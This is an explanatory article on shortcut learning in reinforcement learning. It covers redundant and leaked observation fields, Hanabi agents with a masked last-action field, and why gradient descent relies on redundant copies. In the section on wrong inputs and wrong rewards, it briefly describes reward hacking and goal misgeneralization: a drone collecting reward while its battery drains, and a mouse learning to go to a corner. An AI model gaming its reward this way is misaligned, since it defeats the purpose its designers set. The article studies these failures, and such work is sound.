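# Shortcut learning from redundant or leaked observation fields in reinforcement learning

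## What are redundant and leaked observation fields?

Reinforcement learning trains software, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. The agent's policy is the rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, called the return. An observation usually has many named parts, called observation fields, such as a position, a speed or a clock reading.

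A redundant field repeats something the agent could work out from its other inputs or its own past. A leaked field gives the agent information that the designer meant to withhold or that will be missing once the agent is in use. An agent that learns to depend on either kind can do badly when the field changes or disappears or, in a team, when the agent is paired with a new partner.

### Observations, history and memory

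An observation usually captures only part of the world's state. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an observation function, which maps the true state to a partial and possibly noisy summary. For example, a robot's camera shows the front of a shelf but not what is behind it.

One observation leaves things out, so the history also matters. The history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes policies that use the whole history from policies that use only the current observation. The simplest way to give a policy some history is to feed it the last few observations together. A recurrent neural network is more flexible because it keeps an internal summary and updates it at every step, so a choice can depend on something the agent saw long before.

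People often choose observation fields by experiment. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) trains an agent to pick input signals that explore how a physical system behaves. The agent observes the current state, the previous state, the previous action and a compressed record of the regions already visited. No standard set of fields existed for this task, so the researchers tried several sets and compared their training returns. They warn that too little information produces a poor agent and that too much can make learning harder. Training return is a sensible criterion, but it does not distinguish a field that helps only during training from one that will keep helping afterwards.

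### Teams, self-play and cross-play

The standard model of a team whose members share a reward but each see only part of the state is the Dec-POMDP, short for decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, list its parts:

- a number of agents, each with its own set of actions and set of observations;
- a set of states, with probabilities for the starting state;
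- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after the agents act;
- an observation function, which determines what each agent observes;
- one reward function for the whole team, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

Each agent has only its local history of observations o and actions a, (o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). Its policy maps that history to probabilities over actions. The team's score J is the expected discounted sum of the shared rewards.

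In an invented game, one agent sees which of two boxes holds a prize and raises a red or a blue flag. Its partner sees only the flag and opens a box, and the team scores 1 if the prize is inside. The agents can learn either "red means left" or "red means right", and both work perfectly. A convention is an agreed meaning like this, which goes beyond the action's direct effect and works only if both partners hold it. Which convention emerges may depend only on the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run.

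Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with the partners it trained with. It often produces arbitrary conventions that only those partners share, as Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) note in *Expected Return Symmetries*. Cross-play tests agents from separate runs with each other. If run A produces the pair (A₁, A₂) and run B the pair (B₁, B₂), their cross-play score is

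XP(A, B) = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)].

Wolski and colleagues arrange the scores from many seeds in a square matrix. The average of the diagonal is the self-play score, the average of the other entries is the cross-play score, and the gap is the difference between them. In the flag game, every run scores 1 with itself. If half the runs settle on each convention, two agents from different runs score ½ on average, the same as if the partner guessed.

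Zero-shot coordination aims for separately trained agents to cooperate well the first time they meet. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel et al., 2025) describes the practical goal as finding algorithms whose policies are compatible across implementations, and in particular across seeds. A large gap between agents' performance with their training partners and with separately trained partners suggests arbitrary conventions but doesn't prove them. *OvercookedV2* (2025) points out that some apparent coordination failures arise entirely because the agents meet states they never visited in training.

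### Redundant fields

Write the observation at step t as oₜ = (xₜ, fₜ), where fₜ is the field in question and xₜ is everything else. The field is exactly redundant given the current input if some function g satisfies

fₜ = g(xₜ)

in every situation that can arise. It is exactly redundant given memory if

fₜ = g(x₀, a₀, x₁, …, aₜ₋₁, xₜ).

That list excludes the field's own earlier values because a designer who deletes the field deletes those values too.

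A field that is redundant given the current input is also redundant given memory, but the reverse isn't always true. In the system-identification example, the previous state and previous action add nothing for an agent that remembers the last step, but an agent without memory can't get them any other way. So redundancy depends on the agent as well as the task. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) calls the last-action field of a cooperative card game redundant because its recurrent agent can infer the last action from the board.

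Often the relation is only approximate, so the other inputs predict the field with some error. For a field with discrete values, the conditional entropy H(fₜ | xₜ) measures the uncertainty that remains about the field once the rest of the input is known, and it is zero when the redundancy is exact. The relation may also hold only on the trajectories that the agent's own policy produces. This situation underlies what *Bad Habits* (Suau et al., 2023) calls policy confounding.

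*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser definition. In the game, a human and an AI assistant each see part of the situation. The assistant's observation is redundant if it is statistically independent of the state given the human's observation. This includes any observation that is a function of the human's. Applied to fields, the definition would also count pure noise as redundant, even though the noise can't be computed from the other inputs.

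Under the stricter definition, fₜ = g(xₜ), so for any policy that reads the field, there is another that computes g(xₜ) instead and behaves identically. Deleting the field therefore cannot lower the best score possible in principle. The same holds for a field that is redundant given memory, if the agent remembers enough. Training may still find a worse policy without the field, because the network has to learn g.

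### Leaked fields

A leaked field carries information about the state beyond what the agent's other inputs and history supply. Whether it counts as a leak also depends on whether the designer considers that information off limits, or on where the agent will work. Because the definition depends partly on the designer's intent, no formula can fully capture it.

Leaks are a hazard whenever training happens in a simulator, because the simulator holds the full state. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) describes a common setup for teams of agents in which the learning algorithm sees every agent's observations during training, and possibly the state as well, but the policies must later run without that privileged information. Using the extra information to help training is fine, but it becomes a leak if it is an input to the policy.

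A hypothetical warehouse robot illustrates each kind of field. Its observations include its own position and a target shelf's position, and on some trips it must search for a misplaced box.

| Field | Relation to the robot's other inputs | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the shelf | Follows from the two positions | Exactly redundant given the current input |
| Steps since the start | The robot could keep count | Exactly redundant given memory |
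| Motor temperature | Recent speeds predict it to within a degree or two | Approximately redundant given memory |
| Layout number | In the simulator, it fixes where the misplaced box lies | Leaked |

With the last field, the robot can memorize which box goes with each layout number and never learn to search, but a real warehouse has no layout number.

Knowing that a field is redundant or leaked doesn't tell us whether it will cause harm. Suppose a policy learns to steer using only the distance field, which is redundant because the simulator computes it from the two positions. On the real floor, the distance comes from a range sensor that drifts. Both positions are still correct, but the policy doesn't use them. In a team, a field can cause harm even if it stays accurate, because two agents may have built a convention on it that a new partner doesn't share.

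A leaked field can be harmless. For example, a field might reveal the colour of tomorrow's crates when no good decision depends on it. A policy that ignores the field performs just as well when the field is removed. Ellis and colleagues make a related point about teams: hidden information matters only if it is relevant to some agent's choices and that agent can neither see nor infer it. But a policy may still learn to use the irrelevant colour if the few warehouses in the training set happen to pair blue crates with the left-hand aisle.

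### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the term "shortcut learning" its present meaning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data resembling the training data but fail on data that differ systematically from it. In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learns these locations, so it does no better than chance once the shapes move elsewhere.

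Their medical example is closer to a leaked field. A classifier seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans but performed surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and to use the hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

For agents, a shortcut is a rule that works well in training but relies on an input that becomes unreliable when conditions or partners change. Agents can learn a shortcut even when the input is imperfectly correlated with the task. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train tool-using agents on prompts with superficial cues, and found that the agents learned to choose tools based on those cues. The effect grew with the correlation between cue and task, and largely vanished when the correlation was below about 80%.

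Recent papers have tried to make the definition exact. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) splits a predictor's input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part adds information about the target beyond what the core part carries during training, but adds none during deployment. The paper defines shortcut learning as relying on the spurious part.

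This definition fits the layout number well but not an exactly redundant field. If the spurious part is a function of the core part, it adds no information once the core part is known, even in training. The robot that steers by its distance field would then have no shortcut, which seems wrong.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) gives a better definition, written for robot policies that follow instructions in ordinary language. Let T be the instructed task, U the visual information needed to carry it out, and Z an irrelevant visual cue such as the camera angle. In training, T and Z are statistically dependent. The intended policy chooses its action from U and T, while the shortcut policy chooses from U and Z. Z need not carry any information beyond what T provides. In the paper's basic set-up, each of two tasks has its own viewpoint during training,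 so the viewpoint is redundant with the instruction. The two policies behave differently only when a tester gives the instruction for task A with the view from task B.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, also define shortcuts through conflict. They compare a model's errors on pairs of examples where one feature differs and the other stays the same with its errors on pairs where the reverse holds. If one feature is a function of the other throughout the data, one set of pairs is empty, so the comparison is impossible. Training data alone can't show which of two perfectly matched inputs a policy uses, and finding out requires breaking the match between them.

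### Wrong inputs and wrong rewards

Relying on a wrong input is different from reward hacking, though the two are easy to confuse. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns reward for network coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains dangerously. The drone earns high reward but already fails its purpose during training. An agent that relies on a wrong input earns high reward and fulfills its purpose during training, then does worse on both once the input changes. The two problems need different fixes, since rewriting the reward would not help a robot that reads layout numbers.

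*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) shows that an agent can learn the wrong behavior even when the reward is correct. In the paper's example, a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze, and it may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. The paper scales returns to lie between 0 and 1 and assumes that training stops within some tolerance ε of the best score. A policy that always heads for the corner can meet this standard if the cheese is away from the corner in no more than a fraction ε of training mazes. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, which it says differs from shortcut learning mainly in its emphasis on policies that act as if they had the wrong goal.

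Shortcut learning from redundant or leaked fields is not fully distinct from reward hacking. Geirhos and colleagues treated reward hacking as a form of shortcut learning, and *AI Finds A Way* includes cases where the reward is reasonable but the environment is too loosely constrained. A leaked answer could count as one of those cases. The distinction is still useful when something goes wrong and an engineer must decide whether to inspect the reward or the observation.

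An engineer who suspects that an observation contains redundant or leaked fields faces three questions. The first is how agents come to exploit such fields, even though an exactly redundant one adds no information. The second is what happens when a field is removed or masked (replaced with a constant such as zero). Gerigk and colleagues caution that permanently discarding an input also discards information that other tasks may need. The third is how to audit an observation for shortcuts while training scores still look good.

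## What happened when Hanabi agents lost the last-action field?

The main evidence that a redundant field can lead agents into arbitrary conventions is one paragraph about the card game Hanabi, in Appendix B of *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. Cui and colleagues wanted an agent that signals by colour, but their training runs gave inconsistent results. They reported that training became stable after they masked the last-action field, which records the previous player's move. They published no comparison of runs with and without the field, so this is an informal observation from people who trained many such agents rather than an experimental result.

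### The rules of two-player Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI because success depends on working out why a partner made a move.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. Each player holds five cards. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for every card on the stacks, so a perfect score is 25. On each turn a player makes one of these moves:

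- **Hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches. At least one card must match. A hint costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
- **Discard.** The player throws away a card, draws another and recovers a token. Nobody may discard while the team has all eight tokens.
- **Play.** The player puts down a card, perhaps without knowing what it is. If it is the next card its colour needs, it joins the stack. If not, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives. The player draws a replacement either way.

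Completing a stack also recovers a token, unless the team already has eight. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when each player has had one more turn after someone draws the last card. A team that loses all its lives scores 0.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, which is too few to identify every useful card by both colour and rank. Players therefore infer more from a hint than its literal content. Suppose nobody has played a card yet and your partner tells you which one of your cards is blue. You might infer that it is the blue 1, because your partner wouldn't have mentioned it unless you could play it.

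That reasoning works only if both players use colour hints in the same way. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, describe two strategies common among experienced players. In the colour-based strategy, a colour hint means "play this card" and a rank hint means "keep this card". The rank-based strategy swaps the two meanings. Both are reasonable, but a player who follows one will misread a partner who follows the other.

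### How software encodes the game

An agent receives all this as a string of zeros and ones. The *Hanabi* documentation for PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent environments, lists all 658 bits of the standard two-player observation. They cover the partner's cards, the stacks, the discard pile, the number of cards left in the deck, the tokens and the lives. The last-action field takes up 55 of the 658 bits.

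More than half of the observation, 350 bits, records past hints, with 35 bits for each of the ten cards in the two hands. Of these 35, 25 show which combinations of colour and rank the hints still allow, five show whether a hint has named the card's colour, and five do the same for its rank. The record includes what hints rule out, so if a hint picks out only the first card as red, it also shows that the other four cards in that hand can't be red.

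Bard and colleagues included this record by default so that agents would not have to remember old hints. Their software also offers a minimal observation without it. With the minimal observation and no last-action field, an agent would see a token disappear after a hint but could not find out what the hint was. Whether the last-action field is redundant therefore depends on which other fields the designer switches on. PettingZoo has a third setting that shows players their own cards, which would be a leaked field for an agent meant to play the real game.

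Cui and colleagues don't list their agents' observation bit by bit. Their network design comes from a project that modified Bard and colleagues' software, and an older version of PettingZoo, which ran the original software directly, also produced 658 bits. The PettingZoo layout is therefore a good guide to what the agents saw, though some details may differ.

### Color Bot and the masked field

Cui and colleagues trained two test partners with opposite habits to see how well their agents would play with unfamiliar partners. One of them, Rank Bot, was trained with Other-Play, which shuffles the colours one player sees at the start of each game. Agents trained this way tend to signal a playable card by its rank. If the red 1 and red 2 are on the table and the partner has just drawn the red 3, Rank Bot hints "3", and the partner assumes the card is red and plays it.

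A colour-based counterpart was harder to produce because training did not naturally lead to one. Cui and colleagues gave the agent an extra reward of 0.25 for each colour hint, compared with 1 for adding a card to a stack. Once training had converged, they removed the bonus and trained for another 24 hours to eliminate any behaviour that existed only to collect it.

They found that the bonus could lead to inconsistent results across runs, which made the agent hard to reproduce, so they set the last-action field to zero. They describe the last action as "a shortcut to learn arbitrary conventions" and say it is redundant in their setting because an agent with a recurrent network can infer it from the board. The resulting policy, which they named Color Bot, relies mostly on colour-based conventions.

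The appendix doesn't explain how the shortcut would work, but one possibility is that agents learn arbitrary codes. The bonus rewarded colour hints whatever they meant, so one pair of agents might use "red" to mean "play your newest card", even when that card isn't red, while a pair from another run might use "yellow" for the same message. The last-action field makes such a code easy to learn because it has a separate bit for each colour a hint can name. Without the field, the agent sees a hint mainly as new marks on particular cards, so it may be more likely to read the hint as information about those cards. Cui and colleagues did not test this explanation.

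### What the report leaves out

Cui and colleagues didn't report enough to judge how much masking the last-action field helped. They trained their main agents with five seeds and gave error margins for the scores. For Color Bot, they reported neither the number of runs nor how much the runs varied, with or without the field.

They also don't define "inconsistent". Some runs may have produced agents that hinted by rank, the scores may have varied, or agents from different runs may have been unable to play together. Masking could fix one of these problems without fixing the others. For example, agents from every run could use colour hints but attach different meanings to them.

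Cui and colleagues masked the last-action field to address a problem they blamed on the bonus, and they later removed the bonus and kept training. Their results therefore can't show whether masking would help agents trained on the ordinary reward throughout. Separating the effects of masking and the bonus would take runs that vary each independently.

### How other agents scored with Color Bot

Cui and colleagues paired Color Bot with agents trained with several methods. One was off-belief learning, introduced in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), which trains an agent to treat past moves as if a fixed, known policy had made them. The others were versions of their own k-level method, which trains a sequence of agents, each to play well with the one before it. Their best version adds a final agent that trains with all the others.

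| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Color Bot | With Rank Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 ± 0.37 | not given |
| Off-belief learning | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 ± 0.42 | 14.46 ± 0.59 |
| k-level, one level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 ± 1.77 | 12.36 ± 1.44 |
| k-level, all levels together | 22.29 | 22.14 | 17.21 ± 0.86 | 15.90 ± 0.30 |
| k-level with the final agent | 23.40 | 23.29 | 17.62 ± 0.69 | 17.01 ± 0.45 |

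The Other-Play agents play nearly perfectly with themselves and do well with agents from other Other-Play runs, but they score only 4.05 with Color Bot. Other-Play tends to produce agents that signal by rank, so a low score is expected if Color Bot signals by colour.

The off-belief agents score 21.78 with Color Bot, a partner they did not train with, so Color Bot still plays competently without the last-action field. They score much lower with Rank Bot. Cui and colleagues' best method scores lower than the off-belief agents with Color Bot but does almost equally well with both partners.

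None of these scores shows that masking made the Color Bot runs agree, because the paper doesn't report scores for Color Bots from different seeds paired with each other. Its error margins describe the evaluated agents, and it doesn't state how many Color Bots those agents played with.

### Is the last action really redundant?

The encoding lets readers check the claim that an agent can infer the last action from the board. A hypothetical player could remember the whole board from before the partner's move and compare it with the board afterwards.

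| Part of the last-action field | Bits | Where else the player can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | 2 | It was the partner, since the players alternate |
| Type of move | 4 | Changes in the tokens, lives, stacks and discard pile |
| Who received a hint | 2 | There is only one possible receiver |
| Colour or rank named | 10 | The hint record, if the hint added something |
| Cards the hint picked out | 5 | The hint record, once the player knows the colour or rank |
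| Position of a played or discarded card | 5 | Usually, the partner's hand before and after |
| Identity of that card | 25 | The stacks or the discard pile |
| Whether a played card joined a stack | 1 | The stacks |
| Whether the team recovered a token | 1 | The token count |

Each type of move changes the board differently, so the claim that the last-action field is redundant holds for most moves. A hint uses up a token, while a discard recovers one and adds a card to the discard pile. A successful play adds a card to a stack, and a failed play removes a life.

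It can fail when a hint repeats known information. Any hint that tells the receiver something new also changes the hint record in a way that identifies the hint. Either a card gets a colour or rank mark that it didn't have, or some card loses a colour or rank that was still possible for it. But suppose earlier hints told a player that the first and third cards are red and the fifth is a 4, and the player has drawn no cards since. The partner now hints either "red" or "4" again. The rules allow both, because they only require a matching card. Either hint uses up a token and leaves the hint record unchanged, so only the last-action field shows which one the partner gave.

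A player who remembers the board perfectly can identify a repeated hint by elimination only if no other possible hint would have been a pure repeat. In the most extreme case, the player holds five cards that differ in both colour and rank, and earlier hints have named every colour and rank among them, so all ten possible hints are repeats. If the partner is equally likely to give any of them, the last-action field carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information that the board lacks.

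So the last-action field is not fully redundant, even for an agent with perfect memory. How much this matters depends on how often agents repeat hints, which Cui and colleagues don't report. An agent might repeat a hint despite the apparent waste of a token. A player who has all eight tokens can't discard, and may give a useless hint to avoid a risky play. Agents could also give repeated hints a private meaning, since these hints carry no new literal information that would interfere with it.

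### What the network can remember

The agents' memory is more limited than the imagined player's. Cui and colleagues took their network design from *Learned Belief Search* (2021), which divides the observation into private and public parts. The partner's hand is private because the partner can't see it, and everything else is public.

A three-layer feedforward network, which has no memory, processes the whole current observation. A second branch processes only the public part, using one feedforward layer followed by an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The agent multiplies the two outputs element by element and uses the result to estimate the value of each possible move. *Learned Belief Search* uses this design because it had the highest self-play score of the arrangements tried.

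Because the recurrent branch never receives the partner's hand, the agent can't remember what that hand looked like a turn ago. Suppose the partner discards one of five cards that no hint has ever touched or ruled anything out for. The discard pile shows which card it was, but not whether it was the partner's oldest or newest. To find out, the agent would need to compare the old hand with the new one, but the feedforward branch receives only the new one. In other cases the public hint record can help, because a card's record moves with it when the cards shift position, but here all five records are blank.

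With the field in place, the agent gets the position directly, so masking the field removed some real information. Perhaps training became more stable because recovering the last action took more work, which made arbitrary codes harder to learn, or perhaps because masking removed some of the signals those codes could have used. The first explanation would apply to any redundant field, while the second applies only where masking hides something the agent can't recover.

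The last-action field isn't even approximately redundant for an agent with no memory. Rainbow, one of the agents Bard and colleagues tested, uses only the current observation. The hint record contains what past hints revealed, but without the last-action field Rainbow couldn't distinguish a hint given on the previous turn from one given ten turns earlier.

### Later work

No later paper appears to have repeated the masking step or measured its effect on Hanabi agents. Cui and colleagues promised to release their code and trained agents. The code could show which bits they masked and when during training, but measuring the effect would require new runs.

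*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) still uses this network design. Its Hanabi network has about 5.9 million parameters and the same split between public memory and private input. Results from a masking experiment on this design would therefore also apply to recent agents.

*The Convention Gap* (2026) is closer to the subject, because the observation in its two-player simulator has no separate entry for the last action. Its agents see the hint record, the partner's cards, the stacks, the discard pile, the tokens, the deck size and the turn. But they follow hand-written rules, so they can't show how the missing field affects learning. To check for leaks, the researchers redrew the hidden cards while keeping the observation the same, and no agent changed its move in any of the 1,719 situations sampled. The same check detected all four agents deliberately built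 to use hidden information.

Hu and Sadigh trained a colour-based agent another way, without a bonus reward for colour hints. They wrote an instruction in plain English telling the agent to play the cards whose colour its partner had just pointed out, and otherwise to consider hinting a colour. They asked the language model GPT-3.5 whether each possible reply to each possible last move by the partner fitted the instruction. Training then nudged the agent towards the replies that did.

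This method depends directly on the last action, and Hu and Sadigh say that the observation includes previous actions. Even so, the colour-based agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action, scored almost the same in self-play and cross-play, averaging 23.78 and 23.77 over three seeds. Agents trained the same way but without the instruction also had a small gap, with 23.96 in self-play and 23.77 in cross-play.

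Hu and Sadigh attribute the consistency partly to starting from an off-belief policy rather than training from scratch. That policy has no conventions of its own and plays a card only when the known facts show it is safe. From there, agents can learn a consistent colour convention while the last action remains visible. Cui and colleagues instead used a bonus to push their agents towards colour hints, so masking may still have helped in their case.

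## Why do learners use a field that adds no information?

When one field copies another, many rules fit the training data equally well. Some use only the original, some use only the copy, and most use both. The training method determines which of these rules the learner ends up with, and that rule often depends on the copy.

### A feature and its copy

A linear learner multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it must predict a target that equals a feature x, and it also sees a scaled copy cx, where c is a positive constant. Its prediction is

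w₁x + w₂cx = (w₁ + cw₂)x,

which is perfect whenever w₁ + cw₂ = 1. If c = 3, the weights (1, 0) ignore the copy and the weights (0, ⅓) ignore the original, yet both predict perfectly.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight in proportion to the slope of the error with respect to that weight. Let the error be half the mean squared difference between prediction and target, and let s be the average of x². Then

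error = ½s(w₁ + cw₂ − 1)²,

slope for w₁ = s(w₁ + cw₂ − 1),

slope for w₂ = cs(w₁ + cw₂ − 1).

Every step moves w₂ exactly c times as far as w₁. If both weights start at zero, w₂ = cw₁ throughout training. Substituting this into the condition for a perfect fit gives w₁(1 + c²) = 1, so

w₁ = 1/(1 + c²) and w₂ = c/(1 + c²).

The copy contributes w₂cx to the prediction, which is a fraction c²/(1 + c²) of the total. With c = 3, the weights are 0.1 and 0.3, and the copy contributes 9/10 of the prediction.

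Suppose someone replaces the copy with zero after training. The prediction falls to 0.1x and the mean squared error rises from zero to 0.81s, not much better than the error of s from always predicting zero. Replacing the original with zero instead leaves a prediction of 0.9x and an error of only 0.01s.

A learner trained without the copy would have reached w₁ = 1 and would not have depended on the copy, but training would have taken longer. The gap w₁ + cw₂ − 1 shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 + c², which is 10 here, so the copy makes training ten times as fast at the same small learning rate. An engineer comparing training curves would see the speedup but not the dependence on the copy.

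The example illustrates a general result. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, explain that gradient descent from zero can only reach weights that are combinations of the training inputs. Of all the solutions that fit the training data perfectly, only the one with the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) has that form. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves the same for gradient flow, the version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. A large input needs only a small weight to have a large effect, so the smallest-norm solution relies more on the enlarged copy.

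*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) points out that changing the algorithm, or even its settings, can change which solution training reaches. Adam, a popular training algorithm, adapts its step size for each weight. A lemma by Wilson and colleagues implies that in this example Adam gives both inputs the same weight, 1/(1 + c), so the copy's share is c/(1 + c).

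| Scale of the copy, c | Copy's share with gradient descent | Copy's share with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 90% | 75% |
| 10 | 99% | 91% |

A common precaution is to rescale every input to the same spread, which sets c to 1. This reduces the copy's share only to half, and it does nothing about repeated copies. With gradient descent, nine unscaled copies together take the same 9/10 share as one copy scaled by 3.

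The starting weights also affect how much a learner uses the copy. With c = 1, every step moves both weights by the same amount, so training never changes the difference between them. A run that starts at (½, −½) ends at (1, 0), with no weight on the copy, while a run that starts at (−½, ½) ends at (0, 1), with all its weight on the copy. Neural networks start from random weights that depend on the seed, so two runs with identical training scores can differ in how much they use a redundant field.

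### Networks prefer what is easy to extract

A neural network can transform its inputs as well as weight them, so its use of a feature depends on both the feature's size and how easily the network can extract it. Hermann and Lampinen (*What shapes feature representations?*, 2020) trained image classifiers on pictures in which two features, such as colour and shape, both determined the label. They then froze each classifier and trained a linear decoder to read each feature from the network's internal activity.

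When colour and shape both gave the answer, the decoder could recover colour from the trained networks almost perfectly, but shape much less well. In some layers, it recovered shape less well than it did from an untrained network. It recovered shape better than texture. Colour was also the easiest feature to decode from untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture, so the trained networks most strongly represented the features that were easiest to decode at the start.

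A network can even prefer an easy feature to a more reliable one. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave a network 32 binary inputs. Half encoded an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract, and half encoded a harder one that required combining inputs nonlinearly. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network already preferred the easy feature when that feature matched only 80% of the time.

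Reinforcement learning agents show a similar preference. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) rewarded agents for choosing the odd one out among four objects. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once. In the test, a different object was unique in each feature, and the agents mostly chose the one with the unique colour. But agents that also learned to predict sentences about one of the features, such as shape, chose the object that was unique in that feature more than 85% of the time. Each condition had only three seeds.

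Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They generated data from two features and made one more available by amplifying it, which they define to include both enlarging and repeating it. When both features were 90% predictive, networks preferred the more available one. With enough amplification, networks could prefer it even when it was less predictive. This preference was stronger in deeper networks.

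Their linear models, however, showed little bias, unlike in the example of the copy, because their two features were separate noisy signals, each with some evidence that the other lacked. One weighting was best, and a linear model could reach it by giving the amplified feature a smaller weight. With an exact copy, many weightings are equally good, so nothing corrects the initial preference.

In practice, a near-copy of a field can behave like an exact copy. Suppose x has variance 1 and the copy is 3x plus noise with standard deviation 0.1. The best weights on x and the copy are (1, 0), because the copy only adds noise. Gradient descent first moves to roughly (0.1, 0.3), where the remaining error is under 0.1% of the target's variance. It then moves towards (1, 0) about 10,000 times more slowly. Most training runs would stop long before the weight on the copy got close to zero.

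These two speeds are eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the data vary in each direction. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) apply the same idea to data that fall into clusters, such as many photographs of waterbirds on water and a few of waterbirds on land. They find that the features of the largest clusters have the largest eigenvalues and that networks learn those features first.

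The large clusters also keep more influence after training. Lim and colleagues analyse a linear model in which, when the cluster centres are perpendicular and have length 1, the trained prediction at the centre of a cluster with a fraction π of the data is π/(π + σ²) of the correct value. Here σ² is the variance within clusters. With σ² = 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets 82% of the correct value and one with 5% gets 33%. With σ² = 0.001, both get at least 98%, so the imbalance matters only when the clusters are spread out.

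Some researchers attribute shortcuts mainly to margins. In classification, a margin is the distance between the training examples and the boundary between classes, and standard training tends to enlarge it. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) uses this tendency to explain why models rely on a shortcut even when another feature fully determines the label. But Lim and colleagues show that models can still favour the shortcut when training penalises large margins, so margins can't be the whole explanation.

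### Redundancy that the agent's own policy creates

In these image experiments, the researcher decides how often two features agree. In reinforcement learning, the agent also influences this, because its actions affect what it sees next. *Bad Habits* calls the resulting problem policy confounding, in which the policy creates correlations between observations and rewards that disappear when the agent leaves its usual path.

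The main example in *Bad Habits* is the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal in the starting cell and must walk to the goal of the same colour. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only at the start, so it also receives a record of recent observations.

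At first the agent needs to remember the signal until the end. Then it settles on one route for each colour, going up after green and down after purple. From then on its location reveals the signal, because it takes the upper route only after seeing green. It can ignore the remembered signal and still collect every reward.

The researchers tested this by putting ice in the middle of the maze, so that the agent slides from one route to the other. An agent that remembers the signal can still walk to the correct goal, but the trained agents often went to the wrong one, even though the route they needed had been available throughout training.

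To check that the agents had stopped using the signal, the researchers switched its colour in the agents' record of past observations and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the switch had a strong effect near the goals. By 100,000 steps, it mattered only at the starting cell.

*Bad Habits* describes this with several definitions. A state representation keeps some of the observed variables and drops the rest.

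- It is **Markov** if the kept variables predict the reward and what comes next as well as the full set does, in every state and for every action.
- It is **minimal** if it is Markov and dropping any more variables would stop it being Markov.
- It is **π-minimal** if it meets the same conditions for the states that a particular policy π visits and the actions that π takes there.
- A variable is **superfluous** if no minimal representation contains it.

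In the maze, the minimal representation contains the initial signal and the current location. Under the best policy, the location alone is enough once the agent has left the start.

The formal definition of confounding uses the do-operator, which stands for setting a variable directly instead of observing it. A representation Φ is confounded by policy π if, for some state s and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

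where R^π is the reward, or if the same kind of mismatch holds for the probabilities of what comes next. An agent that reaches the green goal by following the best policy always earns +1, because it only goes there after a green signal. If someone places the agent at the green goal, the reward could be +1 or −1, depending on the signal. The paper proves that whenever a policy makes it possible to drop a variable from a minimal representation, the smaller representation is confounded.

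So far the agent has dropped a variable it should have kept. The opposite mistake is closer to the problem of redundant fields. Proposition 2 states that a π-minimal representation can contain a superfluous variable. The appendix illustrates this with a maze called Watch the Time, where the agent observes its location and the timestep and must reach a goal while avoiding penalty cells. It needs only its location, so the timestep is superfluous.

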